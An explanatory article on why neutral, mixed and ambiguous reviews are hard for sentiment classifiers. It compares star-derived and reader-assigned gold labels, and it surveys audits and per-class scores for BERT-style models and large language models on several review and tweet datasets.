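# Neutral and Divided Reviews in Sentiment Classification: Label Error, Difficulty or Ambiguity

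## What a sentiment label records, and which reviews resist one

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express. A classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a restaurant review, and assigns it one label: positive, negative or, in many systems, neutral. Companies run classifiers on customer reviews. Researchers have also applied them to elections and to citizens' views of government agencies, as Martins, Vaz-de-Melo and Santos note in *Why Do Document-Level Polarity Classifiers Fail?* (2021).

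Most classifiers learn from labeled texts. Developers train a classifier on most of the texts and hold back the rest as a test set. They then compare the classifier's output on each test text with its existing label, called the gold label, which they treat as the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of test texts on which the two match. Despite its name, a gold label is only as reliable as the process that produced it. When the classifier and the gold label disagree, a developer cannot tell from the mismatch alone which is wrong.

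A hard item is a text whose label classifiers fail to match much more often than they do for other texts, whatever the cause. Many hard items are reviews that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, or that human readers disagree about how to label.

### Two sources of gold labels

The cheap source of sentiment labels is the review's author. Review sites ask for a star rating along with the text, and a developer can convert it into a rating-derived label by counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015) used labels of this kind from a collection of almost 35 million Amazon reviews, without paying anyone to read them.

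The other source of labels is a person who sees only the text and judges how it reads. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues collected such labels for 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Three paid annotators rated each sentence, and each phrase inside it, by moving a slider between "very negative" and "very positive". The resulting dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is still a standard test for sentiment classifiers.

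A review's rating can conflict with the label a reader would give its text. One critic wrote that a film "feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine". Rotten Tomatoes had marked this sentence as favourable, because the critic's full review gave the film three stars out of five. Martins and colleagues call such a text discrepant, meaning that its apparent sentiment is the opposite of its author's rating. Both labels can be accurate, because the rating records what the critic thought of the film and the reader label records what the sentence conveys to somebody who reads only that sentence.

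Readers also disagree, so dataset builders usually collect several votes per text and merge them. For *DynaSent*, a set of 121,634 English sentences, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked five crowdworkers to label each sentence positive, negative, neutral or mixed. If at least three chose the same answer, it became the gold label. Otherwise the sentence got no label, as happened to 10,071 of the 94,459 training sentences in the first round, about one in nine.

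Merging the votes loses information, because a sentence gets the same gold label whether its annotators voted five to none, four to one or three to two. A text that annotators labeled differently is a split item, and its majority label doesn't show the disagreement. Potts and colleagues also published DynaSent's individual votes, so anyone can identify the split items. However, they limited the development and test sets to sentences on which at least four annotators agreed, so three-to-two sentences can appear only in the training set.

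### Four kinds of neutral review

In review data, the label "neutral" covers at least four kinds of text that have little in common except the lack of a clear verdict, although the word suggests a single point halfway between praise and blame.

A factual review reports without evaluating. Potts and colleagues gave their workers the example "The book is 972 pages long." A reviewer who states only facts may well hold a strong view. For example, Martins and colleagues' annotators marked a critic's remark that a film "challenges AIDS' stigma" as purely factual, even though the critic had given the film a positive score.

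A mixed review contains both praise and blame but has no clear overall verdict, as in "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough." A review that contains both is not mixed if one side outweighs the other. In the same instructions, Potts and colleagues told workers to label a sentence negative if it praised the food but found the service too bad to make a visit worthwhile.

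Other reviews lean only slightly positive or negative. Socher and colleagues' annotators gave "Light, cute and forgettable" an average of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the most positive. They gave an average of 0.93 to a sentence that placed its film among the greatest family adventures ever. Before the annotators rated them, both sentences were labeled positive.

The last kind depends on context that the text does not supply. "Only go if you're interested in seeing Bening's new facelift" came from a user who had scored the film negatively. Taken literally, the sentence recommends the film to people interested in the facelift. To see that it is negative, a reader has to know that Bening is an actor and recognize the sarcasm.

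A middle label can lump together different kinds of sentence, as Potts and colleagues found when they had their own workers relabel part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Of 229 sentences classed as neutral in the treebank, only 44 received a neutral majority. Workers judged 64 positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and 25 got no majority. Part of the shift must come from the form of the question, since the first annotators moved a slider and the second chose among named categories. Potts and colleagues suspect that people use the middle of a scale for mixed feelings and uncertainty about the author's meaning, as well as for a lack of sentiment.

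### Two meanings of "subjective"

Writers on sentiment use "subjective" in two ways. Zhang and LeCun describe the purpose of sentiment analysis as extracting "subjective information", meaning the opinion an author expresses in a text. Socher and colleagues warned their annotators that the task was "highly subjective" and that the researchers had no right answer in mind. Here the word means that the judgment varies with the person who makes it.

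Readers can agree on what opinion a review expresses, so the fact that reviews are full of opinion doesn't make their labels a matter of opinion. "Not much of a cocktail menu that I saw" expresses an opinion, and all five DynaSent workers who read it labelled it negative. "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" is also entirely opinion, but three workers labelled it mixed and two labelled it negative.

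### How benchmarks removed the middle

The best-known test sets for sentiment have two classes, and their makers got down to two by leaving out the texts in between.

| Dataset | Source of label | Negative | Left out | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | author's score out of 10 | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–10 |
| Yelp, two-class | author's stars | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| Amazon, two-class | author's stars | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
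| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two-class | readers' ratings | negative sentences | neutral sentences | positive sentences |

Stanford distributes the IMDB set as a collection of "highly polar" reviews, and the documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, gives the cut-offs. The published description of the Yelp set is wrong. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, wrote that they counted three- and four-star reviews as positive, and TensorFlow repeats the sentence in its dataset catalogue. A Hugging Face user, Davidg707, in *Fix definition of positive/negative*, matched the two-class test reviews against the version that keeps the star ratings. The negative class contained one- and two-star reviews, the positive class contained four- and five-star reviews, and neither contained three-star reviews.

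The treebank's three-class test set has 2,210 sentences, 389 of them neutral. The two-class version in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) has 1,821, the number left after removing the neutral sentences.

Zhang and LeCun left three-star reviews out of their Amazon set because some are not obviously positive or negative, and they expected cleaner labels without them. They cited earlier studies in which human raters agreed on the polarity of random texts only 60 to 80 percent of the time. They considered adding a neutral class but decided against it, because they wanted classes of equal size and a third would have left fewer examples in each. These are sensible reasons for anyone who wants a large, clean training set, but as a result the two-class test includes none of the collection's 2,892,566 three-star reviews, about one in twelve of the total.

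That decision raises the scores a great deal. Zhang and LeCun's large network, in its better version, reached 95 percent accuracy on the two-class Amazon set and just under 60 percent when it had to predict the exact number of stars. The comparison overstates the difficulty of the middle reviews, since a five-way guess is harder to begin with and confusing four stars with five now counts as a mistake. Potts and colleagues measured the difficulty more directly. They trained a classifier on three classes, starting from the pretrained language model RoBERTa, and scored each class separately by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the classifier finds most texts of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class. On Yelp reviews it scored 90.5 for positive, 89.1 for negative and 59.4 for neutral. On the treebank the neutral score was 43.5. Neutral is the smallest class in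 both test sets, at around a fifth of the texts, which lowers its F1 somewhat. A two-class test would have left out the neutral score and probably raised the other two, because the classifier could no longer mistake a mild complaint for a neutral text.

A high two-class score is therefore little evidence of how a classifier handles neutral reviews. A two-class classifier has to label a statement of a book's page count positive or negative, though neither is correct. Dropping the middle ratings doesn't remove every neutral text either. Martins and colleagues excluded all film reviews with middling scores, but their annotators still judged 100 of the 800 sampled reviews to have no clear polarity.

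### Error, difficulty and ambiguity

A developer who keeps the awkward reviews may find one on which readers disagree. In a sentence from DynaSent, a diner reports that the waitress "helped me pick from the traditional menu" and that the choice ended up being chilli chicken. Three workers labelled the sentence positive and two neutral, so its gold label is positive. The codebook, the written instructions defining the labels, told them to choose positive if the sentence conveys the author's positive evaluation, and neutral if it conveys nothing about the author's sentiment.

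The disagreement may come from a label error, which is a label that its own annotator, or any careful reader of the instructions, would withdraw on a second look. The three annotators who voted positive may have reacted too quickly to the word "helped", and on rereading they would find a plain account of ordering dinner. Or the two who voted neutral may have been skimming. We can't tell from the vote count which side made the mistake, since the majority can be wrong.

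Perhaps the sentence is difficult, meaning that it has one defensible label that people or models easily miss. People seldom mention a waitress's help unless they were glad of it, so on this reading the sentence is positive, and two of the five workers missed the implied gratitude despite taking care.

A text is ambiguous if more than one label is defensible under the instructions, so workers who disagree about it may both be right. The DynaSent instructions do not specify whether goodwill that a reader has to infer counts as conveyed. A worker who counts it will answer positive, a worker who wants a stated evaluation will answer neutral, and neither has a reason to change their answer after a second look.

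That definition includes the words "under the instructions given" because ambiguity depends on the codebook as well as the text. If Potts and colleagues had told workers to label only evaluations that the writer states outright, the same sentence would be neutral, and the three positive votes would be errors. An error belongs to a single vote, so an ambiguous review can also have labelling errors. If a sixth worker had called the chilli chicken sentence negative, that vote would be a mistake, even though the sentence is ambiguous between the other two labels.

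Researchers distinguish label error, difficulty and ambiguity in different ways. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation, which comes from ambiguity in the task and differences between people. A label from a careful annotator who understood the instructions but missed a joke does not fit easily into either group. Martins and colleagues distinguish label noise, which can be corrected, from hard instances, which cannot, and their hard instances include both difficult and ambiguous texts.

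Label error, difficulty and ambiguity should be kept apart because they need different remedies. If a hard item has a label error, the developer should correct the label. If it is difficult, the label is sound and the developer should improve the classifier, perhaps by training it on more examples of implied praise. If it is ambiguous, the mistake is asking for a single answer, and the developer has to change the target, for example by rewriting the codebook or replacing the single gold label with the share of readers who chose each label. Applying the wrong remedy does harm. If the chilli chicken sentence is ambiguous, a developer who settles on positive will mark a classifier down for answering neutral, though neutral is as good. If the two neutral votes were careless mistakes, a developer who keeps the three-to-two split as the target will train the classifier to reproduce them.

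## Finding which reviews a classifier gets wrong, and why

An accuracy score shows how many reviews a classifier got wrong, but people have to read a sample of those reviews to learn what kind they are. Martins and colleagues had people do this for film reviews from Metacritic, a site that publishes reviews by both professional critics ("experts" in the study) and ordinary users. The classifiers they tested are now old, but the audit takes little work, and a developer can repeat it on any collection of rated reviews.

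They collected 415,867 reviews to which reviewers gave a clearly positive or clearly negative score. Metacritic explains to reviewers what its scores mean, so they assumed that reviewers almost never enter the wrong one. Their analysis depends heavily on this assumption, because whenever a text and its score conflict, they trust the score and attribute the conflict to the text.

### The audit step by step

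1. Draw a sample that covers the groups of interest. Martins and colleagues took 800 reviews, 200 for each combination of author (expert or user) and score (positive or negative).
2. Give each text to two annotators who work separately. Each decides whether the review is positive or negative.
3. Ask both annotators whether they are confident in that answer.
4. Ask anyone who is not confident for a reason: the opinions are mixed, the text is purely factual, or the polarity depends on context.
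5. If the two annotators differ on any of these answers, put the same questions to a third.
6. Take the majority answer to each question and compare the polarity with the author's score.

If most annotators were confident, the review is regular when their polarity matches the score and discrepant when it is the opposite. If most were unsure, the review is neutral, even when their guess matched the score. A neutral review also gets whichever reason two annotators gave, or "undefined" if no two gave the same one. "Wow, can't believe the critics on this one", written by someone who liked the film, ended up as undefined.

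Martins and colleagues call neutral and discrepant reviews hard because readers struggled with them. In their samples, 92 of 400 expert reviews (23 percent) were hard, compared with 36 of 400 user reviews (9 percent). Metacritic shows only a short summary of each expert's review, averaging 26 words, while user reviews average 100 words and state opinions more directly. The most common neutral expert reviews were those that need context, often because of irony, while the most common neutral user reviews were mixed. Of the 23 discrepant expert reviews, 20 had positive scores. Martins and colleagues suggest this often happens when a critic likes an acclaimed film, but not enough for full marks, and spends the review explaining what is missing.

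They then tested whether classifiers also do poorly on these reviews. The best of the three they tried was BERT, a Google language model they trained further on other Metacritic reviews.

| Type of review | Share of experts' reviews | Share of users' reviews | BERT's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 77% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Neutral | 17.3% | 7.8% | 76% | 78% |
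| Discrepant | 5.8% | 1.3% | 45% | 0% |

Only the figure for neutral reviews in the last column is a measurement. The 100 and the 0 follow from the definitions, since a review counts as regular only if confident annotators matched its score and as discrepant only if confident annotators missed it. On neutral reviews, BERT was about two percentage points less accurate than the human majority. This small gap suggests that many of these texts don't contain enough information to recover the score.

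### Checking the audit's figures

We can check the figures against each other. For experts, BERT's expected error rate is the share of each type times the error rate on that type:

77% × 6% + 17.3% × 24% + 5.8% × 55% ≈ 4.6% + 4.2% + 3.2% ≈ 12%

Hard reviews contribute 7.3 of those 12 points, or about 61 percent, although they make up less than a quarter of the sample. Martins and colleagues measured this share directly by auditing 5,504 further reviews, sampled from BERT's mistakes and its correct answers. Hard reviews accounted for 64 percent of the sampled mistakes on experts' reviews, close to the calculated figure, and for 56 percent on users' reviews.

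The users' figure fails the same check. The calculation for users gives an error rate of about 8 percent, with only a third of it from hard reviews. This may be partly because the accuracies in the table combine users and experts, and most of the hard reviews behind them came from experts. The annotators also judged a larger share of user reviews to be hard the second time. Even among the user reviews BERT got right, 14 percent were hard, compared with 9 percent in the whole first sample.

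The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. The text describes 100 mistakes and 100 correct answers per group, but the table lists 77 mistakes and 123 correct answers for experts, and 71 and 129 for users, without explanation. The percentages match the table's totals, so the 64 percent is 49 of 77 reviews and could easily be ten points off in either direction.

The breakdown of neutral reviews by reason is even less reliable. The first two annotators gave the same label (regular or one of the reasons) to 88 percent of the reviews, but most reviews are regular, so two people who nearly always answered "regular" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from chance. Kappa was 0.82 for polarity, 0.58 for confidence and 0.49 for the labels. The annotators were fairly consistent about which way a review leaned,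 but much less consistent about whether it was clear and what made it unclear.

The classifier's mistakes are a good place for a developer to start, since an expert review that the classifier got wrong was nearly three times as likely to be hard as a review drawn at random. The correct answers need checking too, because 26 of the 123 expert reviews that BERT got right were neutral. A classifier with only two labels will often match an unclear review's score by luck, so checking only the mistakes understates how many unclear reviews the test set contains.

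The rest of BERT's mistakes fell on regular reviews. Confident readers had labeled these correctly, so they are the best candidates for difficult items. Martins and colleagues found that in some, the reviewer mentions good and bad points but one side clearly outweighs the other. In others, the irony is obvious to a person, as when a reviewer writes that Michael Bay "may think that special effects can substitute for good acting". Martins and colleagues expected newer models with more training to get such reviews right, but not the neutral and discrepant ones.

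### Scores by class since BERT

Many developers no longer train a classifier. They give a large language model a written instruction to label each review, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Martins and colleagues also gave their classifiers only two classes. A test with a third class for neutral reviews shows directly how well a classifier handles neutral text.

Yeshpanov (2026), in *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan*, trained RemBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT, on film reviews written mostly in Russian. Of the reviews the classifier called neutral, 60 percent had a neutral gold label (its precision), and it called 52 percent of the gold-neutral reviews neutral (its recall). Its F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was therefore 56 on neutral reviews, compared with 94 on negative reviews and 97 on positive ones.

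Two other papers give enough detail to compare classes. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 3,000 tweets, 1,000 from each class. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label about 150,000 sentences and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They published counts instead of F1 scores, but the scores can be calculated from the counts.

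| Source | Texts | Classifier | Neutral share | F1, negative | F1, neutral | F1, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeshpanov | Film reviews, Kazakhstan | RemBERT, trained on the same collection | 4.5% | 94 | 56 | 97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tweets | RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 33% | 84 | 73 | 83 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tweets | GPT-4, zero-shot | 33% | 79 | 54 | 78 |
| Messerschmidt and colleagues | Treebank sentences and phrases | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 38% | 74 | 65 | 74 |

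Neutral has the lowest F1 in every row, even though GPT-4o's recall was lowest on positive texts. It matched the human label on 82.6 percent of negative texts, 68.0 percent of neutral ones and 63.6 percent of positive ones. It labeled 31 percent of the positive texts neutral, which lowered the precision of its neutral label.

In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) compared trained classifiers with prompted language models on 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews, 288 of them neutral, and measured how scores changed when the neutral reviews were removed. The best classifier, a Turkish version of BERT called BERTurk that they had trained on similar reviews, found 61 percent of the neutral reviews. Qwen3 32B, the most accurate prompted model that answered every item, found 31 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B found 16 percent. They report recall for the neutral class but not F1, though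 the counts for Llama give an F1 of about 25.

| Model | Accuracy, three classes | Accuracy without neutral reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% | 86.8% |

BERTurk's lead of more than six points over Qwen3 disappears without the neutral reviews. A developer who tested only on positive and negative reviews would conclude that training a classifier doesn't improve results here, which would be wrong for any collection that contains neutral reviews. One weakness of the comparison is that Karakaş and Şimşek first deleted common function words from the reviews, which may have removed some that signal a mixed opinion.

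Larger commercial models also have trouble with three-star reviews. Roumeliotis, Margaris and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of LLM Orchestration and Ensemble Strategies*, gave 5,000 Amazon reviews, 1,000 for each star rating, to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and asked for the exact number of stars. On average, the models missed 64.8 percent of the three-star reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, missing 55.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, missing 77.4 percent. The models usually guessed too low. Their average error on these reviews, counting correct answers as zero, was between 0.63 and 1.04 stars, so a typical miss was probably by one star.

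Some of those misses are weak evidence about the models. One buyer wrote "Product is fine" and gave three stars, but a model predicted four. Another wrote "Didn't work for me" and also gave three stars, but a model predicted one. Nobody could reliably infer the rating from either text, so neutral scores based on star ratings partly measure how people use stars.

Combining the models also helped little. A majority vote of all twelve was right 62.6 percent of the time, against 61.3 percent for the average model, which suggests that they tend to fail on the same reviews. Roumeliotis and colleagues report 71.4 percent when GPT-5 read each review along with the twelve predictions and made the final choice, but that result looks suspicious. In 231 cases GPT-5 chose a rating that none of the twelve had proposed, and it was right every time. Perfect accuracy on the most disputed reviews is hard to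 explain from the text alone, and the true ratings may have leaked into the prompt. A leak there would not affect the individual models' scores. Those scores describe the models of late 2025, and the same companies have since released stronger ones.

### Why neutral text is hard

Neutral reviews are often rare, which partly explains why classifiers do poorly on them. In Yeshpanov's training set, 4 percent of the reviews were neutral and 69 percent positive, so RemBERT had few neutral examples to learn from. A classifier could also miss every neutral review in the test set and still reach 95 percent accuracy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because neutral also scored lowest on the tweets, where all three classes were the same size.

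Neutral also lies between the positive and negative classes, which are seldom confused with each other. GPT-4o labeled only 0.5 percent of the treebank's negative texts positive and 5 percent of its positive texts negative. Nearly all its other mistakes confused neutral with one of the other classes. A classifier can label a neutral text negative or positive by reading it slightly too harshly or generously, and it can mistake weak praise or blame for neutral.

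The neutral class also mixes different kinds of review. A classifier can learn that "superb" and "delightful" go with positive reviews, but there is no comparable vocabulary for a class that includes reviews that give a page count, balance praise and blame evenly, reach a lukewarm verdict or make a joke that needs context. Karakaş and Şimşek argue on similar grounds that neutral is a category with its own boundaries, which a model has to learn, rather than whatever remains after the positive and negative texts are removed.

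Yeshpanov's examples of RemBERT's mistakes show how hard it can be to tell these classes apart. One reviewer found an Indian film quite unlike the ones remembered from childhood and asked, "Where did the dances go?!" The gold label is neutral, but RemBERT predicted negative. Yeshpanov concedes that the question could be mild criticism or a neutral observation, which would make the review ambiguous and RemBERT's answer defensible. Yeshpanov labeled all 100,502 reviews alone, so the dataset can't show whether other readers would have disagreed about the label. As a substitute for a second annotator, Yeshpanov had GPT-4.1 nano label the whole collection, and its labels matched Yeshpanov's for 89.5 percent of the reviews. This can help catch careless slips, but a model's agreement doesn't show how other people would read the neutral reviews.

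### Models that avoid neutral and models that overuse it

If language models always erred in the same direction, a developer could correct for it. Chen and colleagues found models that underuse the neutral label. They took 7,323 tweets that annotators had labeled neutral for SemEval-2017, a public competition, and counted how many each model labeled positive or negative. GPT-4 Turbo did so for 62.5 percent of the tweets, and four other language models for between 76 and 90 percent. RoBERTa, which was trained on tweets from the same competition, did so for 27 percent.

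They attribute this to learned associations between topics and feelings. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, on the grounds that the speaker must be dreading the working week. They show that errors on neutral text correlate with words from certain categories, such as work, money or family, though they acknowledge that this does not establish the cause. The errors leaned clearly towards positive for three of the five language models on the tweets, but towards negative for all five on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments.

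A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that RoBERTa had learned one codebook. It had been trained on thousands of labeled tweets and could learn where those annotators drew the line around neutral, while the language models had little to go on beyond the names of the labels. When Chen and colleagues tested the same RoBERTa on the Reddit comments, which other annotators had labeled, its miss rate on neutral text rose from 27 to 57 percent.

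Vidigal (2026), in *From TextBlob to LLM Agents*, found the opposite fault in customer support at Yugabyte, a database company. Vidigal tried to identify dissatisfied customers from their messages, using the satisfaction ratings they gave afterwards as gold labels. Of 533 rated support requests, 26 had a bad rating. Claude Opus 4.6 called 41 percent of the requests neutral and identified only 10 of the 26. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model, called 23 percent neutral and identified 13. Vidigal suggests safety training may make the larger model overcautious, but notes that three models from one company are too few to settle it.

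An earlier system at Yugabyte used Gemini 2.0 Flash to fill in sentiment along with more than twenty other fields. It answered neutral 69 percent of the time and caught no dissatisfied customers, but its accuracy was still 96.4 percent because almost all customers were satisfied. The new system, which used Gemini 3 Flash with sentiment as its only task, answered neutral 22 percent of the time and caught 17 of the 26 dissatisfied customers. Vidigal credits much of the improvement to the single task, but the new system also had a newer model and read only the customers' own comments, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

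Many of those neutral answers may have been sound readings of the text. One customer who gave a bad rating had written "Please provide a license for YugabyteDB" and then waited two weeks for it. None of the twelve models that Vidigal tested on sentiment alone flagged that request, which is reasonable because the customer was frustrated by a delay that the message does not mention. The instructions also told the models to ignore technical jargon and focus on emotional language, which makes neutral the natural answer to a polite business request.

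The direction of the error depends on the texts, the instructions and the source of the gold labels as well as on the model, so a developer has to measure it for each new collection. To start, it is enough to compare the share of texts the model labels neutral with the share that have a neutral gold label, and to check which labels the model gives the gold-neutral texts it misclassifies.

### What the missed texts have in common

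In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) looked for the features of language behind classifiers' mistakes. They trained four classifiers, from a simple word-counting model to BERT, on six English datasets of reviews, tweets, other short posts and news. Then they collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. They judged the gold label to be incorrect in 277 of these, a quarter, and published the other 836 as a test set. They also tagged the sentences for the difficulties they contained, giving each sentence every tag that applied. They made up most of the examples below to explain the tags.

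| Difficulty | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No sentiment | 214 | "The president will hold a talk tomorrow." |
| Mixed | 185 | "The plot was nice, but a little slow." |
| Non-standard spelling, hashtags | 180 | "It was awesoooome." |
| Desirable feature | 144 | "It had a pool." |
| Idiom | 132 | "It's not my cup of tea." |
| Negation | 97 | "It was not good." |
| World knowledge | 81 | "It was 2 hours from the beach." |
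| Comparison | 68 | "It was better than the first hotel." |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna." |
| Polarity-shifting verb | 50 | "They denied him the scholarship" |

The two largest groups are both kinds of neutral text. However, 55 percent of the mixed sentences had a positive or negative gold label because their positive or negative side seemed stronger. Nearly a third of the mixed sentences contain a clause with "but".

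These counts don't show which features cause mistakes, because idioms, for example, might be just as common in sentences that the classifiers got right. Barnes and colleagues made this comparison for negation. In the correctly classified sentences with a negation, the negation had no bearing on the sentiment 80 percent of the time, compared with only 25 percent in the misclassified ones. The classifiers seemed to have learned to ignore "not" even when it affected the sentiment. Training BERT on the treebank's labels for individual phrases raised its accuracy on the negation sentences from 24 to 39 percent, but its accuracy on irony fell slightly, from 21 to 19 percent.

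de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, repeated the exercise with more human readers. They took 60 reviews from each of three collections, one from Amazon and two of film reviews, that five classifiers built on BERT had all got wrong. Four people judged each review. They first decided whether the model or the gold label was at fault, and then chose a reason.

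The reasons differed by subject. On Amazon the main one was ambivalence, meaning praise and blame with neither side dominant. It accounted for 30 percent of the cases in the paper's results, but the introduction gives the figure as 40 percent. Sarcasm was almost absent on Amazon but was a leading reason in both film collections, so a list of likely causes from one kind of review won't apply to another. The share of wrong gold labels was also higher on Amazon, at 33 percent, compared with 7 percent and 17 percent in the film collections.

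An Amazon review that began "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months" was labeled positive because the buyer had given four or five stars. De Andrade and colleagues count this label as a mistake in the dataset, but under the rules of Martins and colleagues the review would be discrepant and its label valid. The disagreement is about whether to trust the stars, and rereading the text can't resolve it. The buyer may have clicked the wrong star, or may have thought a couple of months was decent for a cheap rope.

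### Where GPT-4o and human readers reach opposite verdicts

When a classifier and human annotators disagree, either could be wrong, so Messerschmidt and colleagues reread some of the treebank texts that GPT-4o and the annotators had labeled differently, one positive and the other negative. There were 2,735 such texts, fewer than 2 percent of the total. Two of the researchers examined 457 of them, split about evenly between those GPT-4o had labeled positive and those it had labeled negative. They worked until they agreed on each text, and sided with GPT-4o on 44 percent of them.

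That average combines two very different rates. The researchers sided with GPT-4o 71 percent of the time when it had said positive and the annotators negative, but only 18 percent of the time when it had said negative and the annotators positive. The way they chose the texts probably explains much of this difference. They kept texts that the annotators had rated positive only if the rating was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They applied no such filter to the negative ones, and many of their examples have ratings between 0.37 and 0.41, close to the 0.4 cut-off between negative and neutral, so the annotators' verdicts on those texts were weak.

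GPT-4o plainly misread some of the 457. It labeled "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" as positive, along with a review that tells readers to rent a different, "much funnier" film. These texts are difficult, and a better model should get them right. In other cases the annotators made the mistake. They rated one sentence negative although it joked that the only pain viewers would feel was hunger. Other cases involve the treebank's separately labeled phrases. The annotators took "Going to win any academy awards" as praise, while GPT-4o called it negative, perhaps because people normally say it with a "not" in front.

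In one review from the remaining group, a critic wrote that a young audience "will probably be perfectly happy with the sloppy slapstick comedy". GPT-4o called this positive and the annotators leaned negative. Messerschmidt and colleagues point out that both can be right, depending on who the statement is for. A parent choosing a film for their children would read it as a recommendation, while an adult choosing one for themselves would read it as a warning.

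## Choosing where labels come from and which categories to offer

A model that labels the review "Product is fine" positive is wrong if the gold label comes from the buyer's three-star rating, but may be right if a reader assigned the label. Dataset builders settle such cases in advance by deciding who supplies the labels, which categories the labelers can choose from and what instructions they follow.

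### The author's rating or a reader's judgment

A star rating can reflect things the reviewer left out of the text, such as a long wait, and it depends on how generous the reviewer usually is with stars. A reader who labels the review can use only the text.

Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, scored the same classifier against labels derived from star ratings and labels assigned by people. They collected 17,012 app-store reviews of ChatGPT, Claude and four other AI assistants, and classified them with a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets. The star-derived labels counted three stars as neutral. Two people also labeled a sample of the reviews from the text alone, without seeing the stars or the classifier's output. The two labelers agreed on 93.6 percent of the 279 reviews that both labeled, and the first author settled the rest.

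| | Star-derived labels (17,012 reviews) | Reader labels (279 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| F1, negative | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| F1, neutral | 13.8 | 53.9 |
| F1, positive | 87.8 | 82.6 |

The neutral score is almost four times as high against reader labels as against star-derived labels. Hossain and colleagues explain that people often write three-star reviews in clearly positive or negative language, so a correct classification of the text will not match the star-derived label. Overall accuracy is slightly higher against the stars, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

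Part of the rise comes from the sample, which had roughly equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews. Neutral reviews are much rarer in the full collection, and F1 tends to be lower for rare classes. We can roughly correct for this if we assume that Hossain and colleagues balanced the sample by the classifier's own labels. The classifier called 89 of the sampled reviews neutral and the readers called 41 neutral, so an F1 of 53.9 means that they agreed on about 35. In the full collection, where the classifier called 9.4 percent of reviews neutral, the same error rates would give a neutral F1 of about 46. This estimate is shaky because it depends on only about six neutral reviews that the classifier missed, but it is still far above 13.8. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the labels. The classifier was still poor at neutral reviews, since readers agreed with only about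 39 percent of its neutral labels.

To estimate how often stars and text disagree, *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) used another RoBERTa model, trained on tweets, to label 16,156 English reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. The model's label differed from the star-derived one for 3,005 reviews, or 18.6 percent.

| Text, according to the classifier | Stars | Share of mismatches |
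|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 38.4% |
| Neutral | 4–5 | 28.3% |
| Negative | 3 | 16.9% |
| Negative | 4–5 | 7.3% |
| Neutral | 1–2 | 5.3% |
| Positive | 1–2 | 3.7% |

One of the two labels was neutral in 89 percent of the mismatches. The other 11 percent, about 2 percent of all the reviews, were outright contradictions, which Martins and colleagues call discrepant.

The total of 18.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often visitors' stars and words conflict. Abaiyan and colleagues tested the classifier on 300 reviews that people had labeled, and it got 17 percent of them wrong. At that error rate, it would have produced mismatches in about 17 percent of reviews even if every visitor's stars had matched their text. Its errors can also hide real mismatches. If the 17 percent figure is accurate, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 percent (18.6 − 17) to about 36 percent (18.6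 + 17). Abaiyan and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatches may be the classifier's errors, but they did not check any by hand.

The variation in mismatches between reviewers is more informative. Positive text with three stars accounted for 27 percent of the mismatches among people who had posted at most five reviews, and 40 percent among those who had posted more than a hundred. Abaiyan and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers save high ratings for exceptional places. If they are right, three stars from a frequent reviewer are more favorable than three stars from a novice, but a developer who converts stars into labels gives both the same label. The evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier may also misread the way experienced reviewers write.

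People can only approximate an author's rating from the text of a review. In *The Rating Game*, Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) had five crowdworkers rate each of 2,000 IMDb film reviews from 1 to 10. They excluded reviews that revealed the author's score or had been used to test the workers, leaving 1,629. Three trained annotators also rated 317 of these. On that subset, the crowdworkers' average and the trained annotators' average were both 0.96 points away from the author's score. About 80 percent of the averages were within one step of the author's score, but slightly more than 5 percent were over two steps away.

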